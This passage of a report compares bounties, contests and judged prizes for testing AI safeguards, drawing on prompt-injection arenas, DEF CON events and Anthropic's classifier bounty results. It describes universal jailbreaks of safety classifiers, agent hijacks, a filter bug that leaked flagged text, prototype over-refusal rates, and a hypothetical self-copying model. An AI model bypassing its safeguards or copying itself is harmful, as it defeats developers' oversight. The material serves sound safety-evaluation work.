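Large contests rely on automatic judges because nobody could read 1.8 million attempts. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used two in most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI model scored the agent's answer out of ten on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. The answer had to score above seven on every criterion. Dziemian and colleagues chose that threshold from experience with earlier contests and didn't test it on the new data.

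A program can check the record to see whether an agent sent an email, but whether an AI judge should have given a six or an eight is much more open to argument, so entrants need a way to appeal. In the agent challenge, entrants received an automatic verdict at once and could ask staff at the UK AI Security Institute to review it. If an appeal succeeded, the submission kept its original time, which mattered because some prizes went to whoever was first. Rowe reports that the institute later drew on its work as a judge when it helped write the British advice on safeguard bypass programmes.

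The institute's role also dealt with a conflict of interest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the agent challenge, and their models were among the targets, so entrants could reasonably distrust a judge employed by one of these companies. At DEF CON in 2024, the judges did include staff of the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that had built the model. Volunteers sat with them to represent the entrants and help people improve their reports. This arrangement costs less than an independent panel but is a weaker safeguard.

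Judges should work from published criteria that the organiser does not change afterwards. The GSMA agreement lets the association change its judging criteria at any time without notice, and makes its decisions final. Such terms could reasonably put off an entrant who is considering a month of unpaid work.

### Copied and automated entries

Gray Swan allowed one account per person in the agent challenge and banned entrants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended. The prompt injection contest removed exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the text, a method that misses copies with even one letter changed. The attack tools in Zorz's account had built-in checks for variety, but one tool passed its check by making trivial changes to the wording.

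Near-copies often come from the same person. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of almost identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One entrant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This discovery is valuable because it points to a weakness that many models share, but a contest that pays for volume would count it 63 times. Judges who group entries into families before awarding prizes can pay well for the first member and little for the rest.

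Written explanations help with this, because someone who has copied an attack will usually struggle to explain how they found it. A 2026 contest on attacking the AI models that drive cars required technical reports from its finalists. After reviewing the reports, the organisers excluded two teams and invalidated their scores, according to *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026).

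Entrants who let an AI do the work are harder to detect. The agent challenge required people to write every attack by hand. Organisers of ordinary hacking contests have tried similar rules. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes one contest, RitzSec, that allowed limited help from AI but not fully automated solutions. Its organisers banned about a hundred teams after the event, always relying on several signs of automation together.

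A ban on automated entries makes sense if the organiser wants to know what people can do, or to keep the ranking fair. It makes less sense if the organiser wants to know what an attacker could do, since attackers can use any tool they like. An organiser who wants to know both could publish separate rankings for manual and automated entries.

### Putting an open question to a panel

In a judged prize, a panel uses its own judgment instead of a scoring rule, and it has to treat each entry as an argument. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports at DEF CON in 2024 to a small peer review. Entrants had to show that OLMo, the Allen Institute's language model, did not match its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims the model could not meet. The judges considered whether each failure was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation.

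The judges saved time by making quick checks first and reading closely only the reports that passed. They returned most reports at the first stage, usually because a report showed only one example of a known failure. The system recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the attempts where the model had answered well. The judges also needed specialists' help with questions such as points of law or whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider telling people not to use the model that way.

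This took a lot of work for a two-day event, but it produced findings that a contest with a scoreboard would have missed. A policy researcher noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to allow its use for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, which was sometimes wrong. The developer changed the documentation to exclude that use. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the event as less flashy and more procedural than the one in 2023.

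Language models usually get better at a task as they get larger. In 2022 a group of researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $250,000 for examples of important tasks where larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that eleven entries won third prizes, advertised at $5,000 each, and that the panel awarded no second prizes and no grand prize. The organisers therefore kept most of the money. A panel needs the freedom to withhold prizes, because otherwise it has to give $100,000 to the best entry, however weak, but the rules must state this clearly.

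The prize also shows how quickly a finding about AI models can go out of date. The winners correctly described the models of the time, but Wei, Kim and colleagues soon retested the eleven winning tasks on larger models and found that performance kept getting worse on only four of them (*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-shaped*). A panel that wants lasting results could hold back part of each prize until somebody has repeated the test on the next generation of models.

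In August 2025, OpenAI held a $500,000 challenge to find previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b. Experts from OpenAI and other developers judged the entries. When a model is downloadable, the organiser doesn't need to freeze it for the contest, since every entrant and judge can use an identical copy. But OpenAI could not repair copies already downloaded, so the challenge was more useful for improving later models and warning users of this one. OpenAI promised to publish a set of tests based on the confirmed findings.

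A contest judged by a panel can also be small and cheap. At DEF CON in 2025, Gray Swan offered four $250 prizes for the attacks its judges found most interesting, and told entrants that speed would not count.

### Contests for finding bias

Bias suits a judging panel because there is often no line of code to correct. The remedy may be new training data, a warning in the documentation or the removal of a feature. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025), in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, searched for schemes that pay outsiders to find bias in AI systems and found five, all American. People call them bounties, but all five were time-limited contests. Public prize funds ranged from $7,000 to $24,000, much less than the sums for jailbreaks.

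Twitter ran the first such contest in 2021. Users had complained that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and the company had already studied the problem and partly withdrawn the tool. It then gave outsiders one week to find further harms. First prize was $3,500, with separate $1,000 prizes for the most innovative entry and the most widely applicable one. Four judges used a published scoring rule that gave more points for unintentional harms than for those that required a doctored image, then multiplied the points according to factors such as severity and the number of people affected.

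That last multiplier was a mistake, or at least had a serious drawback. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, argued that the multiplier discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. An organiser who wants to find such harms could score how badly a flaw affects each person and ignore how many people it affects, or set aside a prize for flaws that affect minorities. The group also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, which would have shown other organisers how the rule worked in practice.

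Points influenced the 2023 DEF CON event in a cruder way. KQED reported that a false claim about a historical figure earned 20 points and bias against a group of people earned 50. The difference presumably reflected how hard or how serious the organisers thought each flaw was, and it gave entrants a reason to spend more of their time looking for bias.

Critics also thought Twitter had chosen a safe target. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, called the cropping tool unimportant compared with the algorithms that choose what users see. About 25 entrants received nothing. Twitter held no further contest of this kind. Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found no other company that had run one on its own AI.

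The organisers of Twitter's contest founded a nonprofit, Bias Buccaneers, which in 2022 offered $16,000 for models that label skin tone, age and perceived gender in pictures of artificial faces. Kucenko and colleagues could not find an announcement of the winners. Humane Intelligence, whose leader Rumman Chowdhury had led the team behind Twitter's contest, ran three challenges with about $10,000 each. One, with the Indian Forest Service, was about choosing where to plant trees.

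In early 2024 the US Defense Department offered $24,000 for finding bias in a language model's answers. Its chief digital and AI office, which Congress had just told to develop a bounty for AI models, ran the contest. The contest was open to anyone in the United States and required no programming. The winner found, among other things, that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men.

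The winner was a security professional, and most winners of the other contests also had technical backgrounds. That is a weakness, because people harmed by a bias are often the first to notice it, and few of them can write the code that Twitter asked for. Humane Intelligence's beginners' levels help somewhat. Singapore's approach may work better. Late in 2024 its media regulator recruited more than 350 people in nine countries to test four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). A native speaker can spot an insulting stereotype without knowing machine learning.

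### Deciding what to release

Entrants, sponsors and the public all have a claim on the results, so the organiser should state in the rules what each will receive. For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The British and American government institutes received everything. The public received the test environment and 95 attacks on an open-weight model, none of which had worked on a closed model. Researchers can also ask for a test against a larger private set. This is a sensible compromise because outsiders can check the method without getting a collection of attacks that work on popular products.

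Organisers should also agree beforehand whether to name the models. Gray Swan's results for the agent challenge still leave seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request. Some of the models in that contest were not yet on sale, and their developers might not have entered them if they had to be named. But customers can't use a score for a pseudonym such as "Model Pollux" to choose between products.

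Readers also need to know who wrote the analysis. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reproduces a summary of the 2023 results. The summary's writers included staff of Google and Cohere, two of the companies being tested. They disclosed this, said they had worked independently, and sent the report to all their partners for review before publication.

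Entrants will want to publish their own work. Twitter let its entrants publish after a fixed period without asking permission, and Bias Buccaneers let its entrants keep all rights to their submissions. Those terms suit contests about bias, where publishing a flaw does little to help an attacker. Gray Swan's 30-day secrecy period may be too short for a developer to fix a jailbreak, so a contest on dangerous capabilities should keep the methods secret for longer.

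## Reading the results of a scheme

When a bounty ends without a valid report, the safeguard may be strong, or too few capable people may have attacked it. Anthropic has published unusually full results for one of its safeguards, so outsiders can check what conclusions can be drawn from them.

### Anthropic's bounty and demonstration

Anthropic trains its screening models, called Constitutional Classifiers, on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow. It first ran an invitation-only bounty on a prototype. In February 2025 it put a guarded model online for a week and let anyone attack it. In both cases Anthropic wanted to know whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak. It described the bounty in a paper and announced the results of the public demonstration online.

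| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| People | 800 applied, 405 received invitations, about 183 were active | 339 |
| Effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours and 300,000 chats |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
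| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four entries cleared all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours for the bounty is the low end of its estimate, which it calculated from usage logs and adjusted using participants' own reports. Those reports may be too high. The 339 people counted in the demonstration were probably only those who passed the first question, because a chart of the results shows the same number for that group, so more people may have tried.

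The bounty's participants got some forbidden answers. Anthropic compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would produce, and paid on a sliding scale for answers with at least half as much detail. Nine of the 113 reports reached that threshold on more than six questions. More than 30 reports reached it on the easiest question, and four did on the hardest. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The paper's breakdown of the results largely answers this objection, but people who read only the headline will miss it.

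Some of the partial successes were less serious than their scores suggest. According to Anthropic, the best reports mostly exploited the marking scheme, for example with long answers that collected points but had little practical use. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

One report at first seemed to describe a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions. Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it, and did not count the report as a universal jailbreak. Excluding it is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well the classifiers recognise dangerous material, but an attacker who used the same error would still have got the answers.

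Several differences made the demonstration easier to beat. It had fewer questions, and an automatic marker told people whether an answer was detailed enough. In the bounty, most participants got one retry after feedback. The demonstration's safeguard was probably also less strict. The bounty's prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product nearly unusable. For the demonstration, Anthropic most likely used something close to the improved version in its paper, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Prize money may also have helped, since Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day and nobody cleared every question until the sixth.

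Chance could also explain the difference. If both systems were equally weak, and people found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as they did in the demonstration, a bounty with 4,720 hours of searching would still find none about 28% of the time. The two results are therefore poor evidence that the prototype was stronger.

### What a result of zero rules out

Suppose people search for 3,000 hours and find nothing. Assume that every hour has the same small chance of producing a finding, whoever is searching and whatever others have already tried. If findings arrive at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none is e<sup>−3000*r*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

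e<sup>−3000*r*</sup> = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20) ÷ 3000 ≈ 0.001

That is about one finding per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were any higher, the search would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one finding. When a search finds nothing, dividing 3 by the number of hours gives roughly this bound, because ln(20) is almost exactly 3. For Anthropic's central estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound is about one finding per 1,600 hours.

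Even if the assumptions hold, one finding per 1,000 hours is not very reassuring. At that rate, a hundred attackers who each spend 40 hours would find four universal jailbreaks on average, and they need only one if they share it.

The assumptions rarely hold, partly because skill is very uneven. If only 300 of the 3,000 hours came from people with any real chance of success, the bound for people like them is one finding per 100 hours, ten times worse. Only four entries in the demonstration cleared every question, which suggests that such people are rare.

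The total hours spent on a bounty don't show how long each participant kept trying, which also matters. Anthropic counted someone as active after 15 queries and three blocks, and the average active participant spent about 26 hours on the bounty, or 16 if the total was nearer 3,000. In later tests, finding a universal jailbreak took 27 hours on average against one system and 100 hours against a stronger one. If an attacker first has to learn how a system behaves, a hundred people who each give up after 16 hours are less dangerous than sixteen people who each keep going for 100, although the calculation treats the groups as equal because both spend 1,600 hours.

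The bound also covers only what participants were told to look for. In the bounty, that was one method that worked on ten particular questions in a chat with one version of the model. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also keep it to use or sell instead of reporting it. If one participant in the 3,000-hour search had done so, the correct bound would be about one finding per 630 hours.

### Later versions of the classifiers

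In January 2026 Anthropic published results for four newer systems, which bounty participants had attacked using eight questions each. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
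| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap check, then a stronger one on suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| A check on the model's internal activity, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The system with separate checks has the same basic design as the 2024 prototype, but it refused only 0.07% of ordinary traffic. Participants found four universal jailbreaks in it, so the prototype's clean result did not hold for a version that people could use.

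Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in the system that combined a low-compute check with a stronger one. Expert testers outside the bounty did, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. This is the clearest evidence in Anthropic's record that a bounty can fail to find a universal jailbreak because of who took part.

The newest system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, and Anthropic calls it the most robust of the four, but that rate rests on a single finding. If the newest system were no stronger than the one with separate checks, and attempts were independent, a gap at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak, which rules out only rates above about one per 580 hours. The bounty alone does not prove that the newest system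 is better, though it may well be, since Anthropic also has automated tests that favour its components.

### Estimating what two groups missed

When a scheme produces findings, an organiser may want to know how many flaws remain. One method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

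Suppose two groups independently test the online shop's assistant. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, so together they have found 25 different flaws. The second group found 10 of the first group's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of the flaws that exist. Its own 15 would then be half of the total:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

On this estimate, five flaws remain unseen. The method assumes that the assistant does not change between the two searches, that the groups don't share ideas, and that every flaw is equally easy for a given group to find. It doesn't matter if one group is better than the other overall.

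The estimate can be far too low if both groups are good at finding the same flaws. Suppose the assistant has 10 obvious flaws, which both groups find, and 100 obscure ones, of which one group finds 10 and the other finds 5. More likely than not, the groups will have no obscure flaws in common. Their lists will then have 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 shared, as before, so the estimate is still 30. But the true total is 110, and 85 flaws remain unfound.

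The estimate is unstable when the groups do little testing. If one group stops after finding four flaws and the other after finding three, one shared flaw gives an estimated total of 12, and two shared flaws give 6. If they share none, the method gives no estimate. The estimate is also limited to what the groups test, so if both test only text, the shop learns nothing about flaws in how the assistant handles pictures.

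Withheld findings can be worse. If the second group keeps its five new flaws and reports only the ten that the first group also found, the estimate is 20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 20, and the organiser will conclude that nobody missed anything. A triager's decisions about duplicates can also distort the estimate. With the original lists, a triager who accepted only six of the ten matches would raise it from 30 to 50.

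Most bounties can't use this method because they pay only the first finder. A person who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw has little reason to report it too, so the organiser can't tell how much the searches overlap. An organiser who wants the estimate has to pay both groups for the same flaw.

### When people find a lot

A confirmed finding proves that a flaw exists, while an empty list is weaker evidence that a system has none. But the number of findings is a poor measure of how weak a system is, because it also grows with the number of participants, the generosity of the rules and the number of near-duplicates.

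The timing of new kinds of findings is a more useful guide to how much is left to find. In Anthropic's demonstration, all four successes came in the last two days, so another week would probably have brought more. If the last weeks of a scheme bring only duplicates, the participants may have found most of what they can. A group with different skills could still find other flaws.

### OpenAI's six rewards

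OpenAI's safety bounty has the opposite problem. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities since July 2025. The average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum.

These figures almost certainly concern the public Safety Bug Bounty. The post discusses OpenAI's biology programme separately, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the company's security bounty had already rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn counted two rewards, averaging $500, on the scheme's Bugcrowd page a few days after it opened. A total of six some weeks later is plausible.

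The post's start date of July 2025 looks wrong, because OpenAI launched the public bounty on 25 March 2026. The date may come from a different scheme that month, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), or OpenAI may have used the Bugcrowd page privately before the launch. The post describes the biology challenge for GPT-5.5 as temporary, so it predates 9 July 2026, when OpenAI announced a permanent programme. The public bounty had therefore been open for at most fifteen weeks when the post was written, not a year.

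Six is still a small number compared with the results of OpenAI's security bounty. About nine weeks after its launch in 2023, the bounty had accepted 50 vulnerabilities and more than 4,500 researchers had signed up, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*.

According to the post, OpenAI's systems are most likely already robust. Other possibilities it gives are that too few people know about the bounty, or that OpenAI defines valid findings narrowly to save money. Saving money is an unlikely motive, since six rewards at the top rate of $7,500 would cost only $45,000.

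OpenAI's bounty rules are strict, since they exclude jailbreaks and require agent hijacks to work at least half the time. The post mistakenly applies this success rate to every report, but OpenAI's announcement applies it only to agent hijacks. The detailed rules, which the post quotes, also allow for less reliable attacks with a high impact.

A shortage of skilled hunters is plausible too, mainly because the pay is low. For someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, $250 covers two and a half hours' work, even if payment is certain. OpenAI's own security bounty is a more attractive use of their time.

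Robust safeguards are less plausible as the main explanation. In the large 2025 contest on AI agents, every model failed in every scenario, including OpenAI's o3. That model is now old, and OpenAI's products have protections that a simulated contest leaves out, so safeguards may explain some of the shortfall. But strict rules and low pay probably explain more of it.

OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing how many reports it received and why it rejected them. Only twenty reports would suggest a lack of hunters, while hundreds of rejections for being out of scope would suggest that the rules were the cause. Concluding that the safeguards are robust would require evidence that many skilled people seriously tried to break them within the rules and failed.

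Outsiders know even less about the biology programme. OpenAI's secrecy terms would stop a winner from announcing a success. In July 2026 the company doubled the reward to $50,000, perhaps because nobody had won, or because somebody had and it wanted more successes.

### What an organiser should publish

Anthropic's disclosures are a good model for other organisers, though not a perfect one.

| What to publish | Why outsiders need it | What Anthropic disclosed |
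|---|---|---|
| The model, the safeguards and how often they refuse ordinary requests | A filter that blocks nearly everything is hard to beat and of little use | The prototype refused about 44% of traffic |
| The test for a valid finding, and known marking errors | A different pass mark can change the result | Results at two pass marks; in the demonstration, 0.26% of markings would have changed on a rerun |
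| How many people took part, and their experience | A zero from beginners means little | Numbers invited and active, with a general description of their backgrounds |
| Hours worked, with a range, and how they were spread | A few long searches differ from many short ones | An estimate with a 90% interval |
| Reports received, rejected, duplicated and partly successful | A count of rewards hides everything else | 113 reports, with success rates for each question |
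| Payments and secrecy terms | Both affect what people report and what they can say later | Total payments, and the terms of its current programme |
| Later failures, including those found outside the scheme | They are the best check on a clean result | Universal jailbreaks in later systems |

An organiser can share all of this without revealing how an attack works. The yearly totals in the model clause proposed earlier would cover reports and payments, but an organiser would have to add the information about people and effort. The forum post also asks companies to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, in as much detail as is safe. The rejected reports would be especially useful because they would help finders judge in advance whether a flaw is worth their time.

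Where a report places a finding also matters. Anthropic mentioned the outside experts' universal jailbreaks only in a footnote. They change how readers should interpret the bounty's count of zero for that system, so they belonged beside that count in the main results.

Anthropic's current programme binds only participants to secrecy, and Anthropic may publish anything they submit. A company with such terms could publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. It can guard against that suspicion by announcing, before the scheme opens, which numbers it will release and on what date. Outsiders will then at least know to ask why if no numbers appear by that date.

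## Choosing between a bounty, a contest, a prize and contracted testing

A bounty pays researchers for the flaws they find, while a contest with a guaranteed prize fund pays them for their effort. The same budget can therefore attract very different amounts of searching under the two schemes, and the difference is largest when the system is hard to break.

### What $100,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $100,000 and could offer ten bounties of $10,000 to people who value their time at $50 an hour. An 80-hour search uses $4,000 worth of a searcher's time, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a reward is above 40%. To earn the reward, a valid flaw has to exist, and the searcher has to find it and report it before anyone else does. A searcher who puts the chances of these at 60%, 70% and 80% has about a 34% chance of a reward, which is too low to justify the search.

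If the developer runs a contest instead and 100 equally skilled people enter, each can expect to win $1,000 on average, which justifies 20 hours of work. Together they spend 2,000 hours searching, whether or not there is anything to find. But the developer must promise to pay out the whole fund, because otherwise entrants face the same gamble as bounty hunters. It also needs a way to rank entrants if nobody succeeds.

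People who care only about money would also put up to 2,000 hours into the bounty if they were sure that all ten rewards would be paid, but almost none if they thought the system was nearly unbreakable. A bounty therefore attracts the least searching when the safeguards look strongest, which is when a developer would most like evidence that they work.

Contracted testing at $50 an hour also comes to 2,000 hours, though specialists usually charge far more. The developer can tell testers what to cover, including tedious work, and the testers know they will be paid. However, the search is limited to people the developer thought to hire.

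### Where the arithmetic is too simple

Entrants don't simply divide a prize fund by their number. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, worked out how hard people compete for a single prize when each tries to earn as much as possible. Their model of trial-and-error problems suits attacks on AI models fairly well, because an entrant can see whether an attempt worked before submitting it. If each hour buys one attempt, the prize is *A*, an hour costs *c* and there are *n* entrants, each works for *A*(*n* − 1) ÷ (*n*<sup>2</sup>*c*) hours. For $100,000 and $50 an hour, this gives:

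| Entrants | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 1,980 |

Each entrant does less work as rivals join, but the total rises towards 2,000. For problems like this, open entry is best for a sponsor that cares only about the best result, while fewer entrants are better if the sponsor cares about the average entry.

Joining also takes time. If joining costs each entrant *f*, the contest can support at most √(*A* ÷ *f*) people. If reading the rules and setting up take five hours, valued at $250, the limit is 20 entrants rather than 100. An organiser who wants many entrants should therefore make joining quick and easy. Terwiesch and Xu suggest that covering part of entrants' joining costs may even be worthwhile.

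*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested how extra rivals affected scores on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write algorithms. It compared 9,661 contests on 645 problems, nearly all with 15 to 20 competitors. Each extra rival lowered the average score by about five points, from a mean of 283. The best score also fell by about five points per extra rival on problems of a single familiar type, but it rose by about two on problems that combined several types, where the right approach was less obvious.

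This suggests keeping the field small when the target is well understood, such as the online shop's order lookup, and opening entry to everyone when nobody knows what to look for. But writing algorithms differs from attacking a model. The organiser of a flaw contest also wants many different findings, which neither the average nor the best score measures. Money may also matter less than the arithmetic implies. Only about a third of TopCoder's algorithm contests had cash prizes, and its executives told Boudreau and colleagues that performance was much the same without prizes.

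With a bounty, inviting more people does not ensure that someone finds the flaw. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models people who know their own cost of searching and join only if the expected reward covers it. As the organiser invites more people, each person's chance of winning the reward falls, and a smaller share of them search. In one example, scaled here to a $10,000 reward, anyone who searches has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and nobody can search for less than $2,500. However many people the organiser invites, only about three search on average, and at least 20% of the time nobody finds the flaw. A large enough crowd is almost certain to succeed only if some people would search at no cost to themselves, perhaps because they enjoy it.

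Inviting more people can even slightly reduce the chance of success. In another of the examples, it falls from 31.1% with two people to 29.2% with four, then starts to recover. This doesn't happen when the flaw is hard enough to find, as it probably is in any safeguard worth testing. A paid expert who competes for the same reward also discourages other searchers, which is a reason to finish contracted testing before opening a bounty on the same target.

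An organiser can make a bounty pay partly for effort by planting a flaw for searchers to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) shows that one planted flaw is enough, and that it helps most when the budget is small or the organiser places a high value on finding real flaws. The searcher with a 34% chance of $10,000 expects to earn about $3,400 for $4,000 worth of time. Adding a 50% chance of claiming $2,000 for a planted flaw raises the expected earnings to about $4,400, which makes the search worthwhile.

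The number of people who find the planted flaw also indicates how many searched seriously, which an absence of reports does not. Triagers could prioritise other reports from those people. To prove later that the flaw was there from the start, the organiser can publish a cryptographic commitment at the outset, which keeps the details secret and cannot be altered afterwards. With an AI system, the organiser should plant something harmless, such as a fictitious order in a test copy of the shop's assistant, and never a real gap in a live safeguard.

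### Six questions

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone use a finding to do serious harm, even after a fix? | Contracted testing, or a bounty for vetted people | Any instrument, open to the public |
| Can the organiser check and answer the reports it will get? | Any instrument | Contracted testing, or only a disclosure channel |
| Can it specify the flaw in advance? | Bounty or contest | Judged prize, or contracted testing with a loose brief |
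| Can it fix what people find? | Bounty | Contracted testing or a contest before release |
| Will the system keep changing? | Standing bounty | Contest, or one round of contracted testing |
| Does it need to compare models? | Contest | Whatever the other answers favour |

The questions about danger and reports come first because they can rule out a scheme. A company that cannot read all the reports it would receive should not open a public bounty, even if one would suit its product. A contest with automatic judging requires less reading and ends on a known date, so it may suit a company that could not keep up with an ongoing bounty.

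An imperfect fix can still justify a bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and a developer still benefits if it only makes the attack much harder. If it can do nothing about the flaws reported, it is paying only to learn what they are.

A standing bounty suits a model that keeps changing, because each new version may bring new flaws. Bringing in new testers also helps. Maillart and colleagues modelled a researcher's chance of finding another bug as falling with each one found, so one person can expect to find only a limited number in any programme. A developer that relies on contracted testers should therefore replace some of them periodically.

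Bounties are poor at comparing models because hunters choose where to look, while a contest can give every model a similar number of attackers.

The answers will often point to different instruments, and a developer can then use several in turn.

### Four cases

A standing public bounty fits well for, say, an AI agent that is already on sale, reads customers' email and books their travel, provided that someone has time to read the reports. Its developer can define a flaw as any booking the agent makes or message it sends on a stranger's instructions. The developer can also restrict what the agent is able to do and updates the product every few weeks, so most reports are dangerous only until the repair. It should still hire testers before each major release, since bounty hunters usually arrive at the same time as customers. If the developer has not yet chosen a model to build on, a contest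 between the candidates would help.

A public scheme is too dangerous for a biology safeguard that the developer has not yet released. A closed bounty is possible, because a fixed list of questions is enough to define the flaw. But if the safeguard is strong, few people will search for weeks on the chance of a reward, so the developer should pay mainly for testers' time. It might spend $60,000 on 1,200 hours of testing, or fewer hours at specialists' rates, and keep $40,000 to reward successes, so that testers have a reason to continue if they find nothing in the first week. Once the safeguard is in use, the developer can run a closed bounty to look for newer methods. The bounty should not replace contracted testing, because outside experts found universal jailbreaks in one of Anthropic's systems that its bounty participants had missed.

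The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people download, so it should spend nearly all of its testing budget before publication. Contracted testers can retrain the model to find out what it would do without its safeguards. A contest on a hosted copy could cover less dangerous failures. The testing will achieve little unless the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release if the results are bad.

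Once a model's weights are published, a bounty for ways to bypass its safeguards makes little sense. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, points out that reports may now also concern retrained copies that nobody controls. A disclosure channel is still useful because the developer can warn people who run the model. A judged prize like OpenAI's in 2025 is also still useful.

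The last case is a search for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. A judged prize with open entry is the natural choice here, because a bounty or a scored contest needs a definition of the flaw in advance. Patrick Levermore describes an early attempt in a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, written in the first half of 2023. In 2022 OpenAI asked the public for feedback on problematic answers from ChatGPT and gave 20 people $500 each in credits. It received 1,500 entries, but one researcher felt that the company learned little that was new from any of them. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of the same underlying problem.

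Vague criteria also put people off. Organisers of other AI prizes told Levermore that precise criteria attract more talented entrants. This fits the model by Terwiesch and Xu, in which people work less when winning depends more on the judges' taste. Adam Gleave suggested that a hunter propose an effect to look for and that the organiser, before the work starts, name a sum for demonstrating it. The hunter then doesn't have to guess what the judges will like, but still bears the risk that the effect isn't there.

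### Three formats and their prices

Levermore recommended three formats for trials and estimated what each would cost.

| Format | Prizes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| An independent body or a government defines dangerous capabilities, and anyone may try to get a publicly available model to show one | $1,000 to $1 million | $500,000 and four months of staff time |
| A panel judges examples of a model doing what its developer tried to prevent | $100 to $10,000 | $50,000 and six weeks of staff time |
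| About 20 vetted people test a private system for a week | Up to $100,000, plus expenses | $260,000 and at least four months of staff time |

The first format is a bounty, the second is a judged prize, and the third combines prizes with some features of contracted testing. All the costs are rough guesses from 2023, when few developers had tried anything similar. Levermore preferred the first format because its precise criteria and large prizes should attract skilled people, and because it does not depend on developers to run it.

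Levermore supported trials of bounties but was unsure whether they would keep doing more good than harm as models became more capable. A prize for showing a dangerous capability pays strangers to produce it. Professional testers would work in an isolated environment, but a careless hunter might send a phishing scam to real people or set off a model that can copy itself across the internet. Hunters could also spread their methods. Levermore therefore proposed a yearly review of whether public testing was still safe, and advised against bounties if the risk grew too high, which seemed possible but unlikely at the time.

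Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, argued in an interview for the report that well-funded criminals will find any dangerous misuse anyway, and that bounties make it more likely that somebody well-meaning finds it first. HackerOne has an interest in selling bounties, but the argument is good when the developer can then block the misuse. It is much weaker when the capability remains in the model after everyone has learned of it. Levermore's preferred format therefore looks like the first one to give up as models improve. A bounty for getting past safeguards is easier to defend, at least with vetted participants, because the developer can use the findings to strengthen those safeguards.

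Levermore also worried that private bounties would pay people to keep quiet about failures they would otherwise have published. Rethink Priorities therefore recommends that organisers publish findings by default and explain publicly when they think one is too dangerous to release.

### What to have in place first

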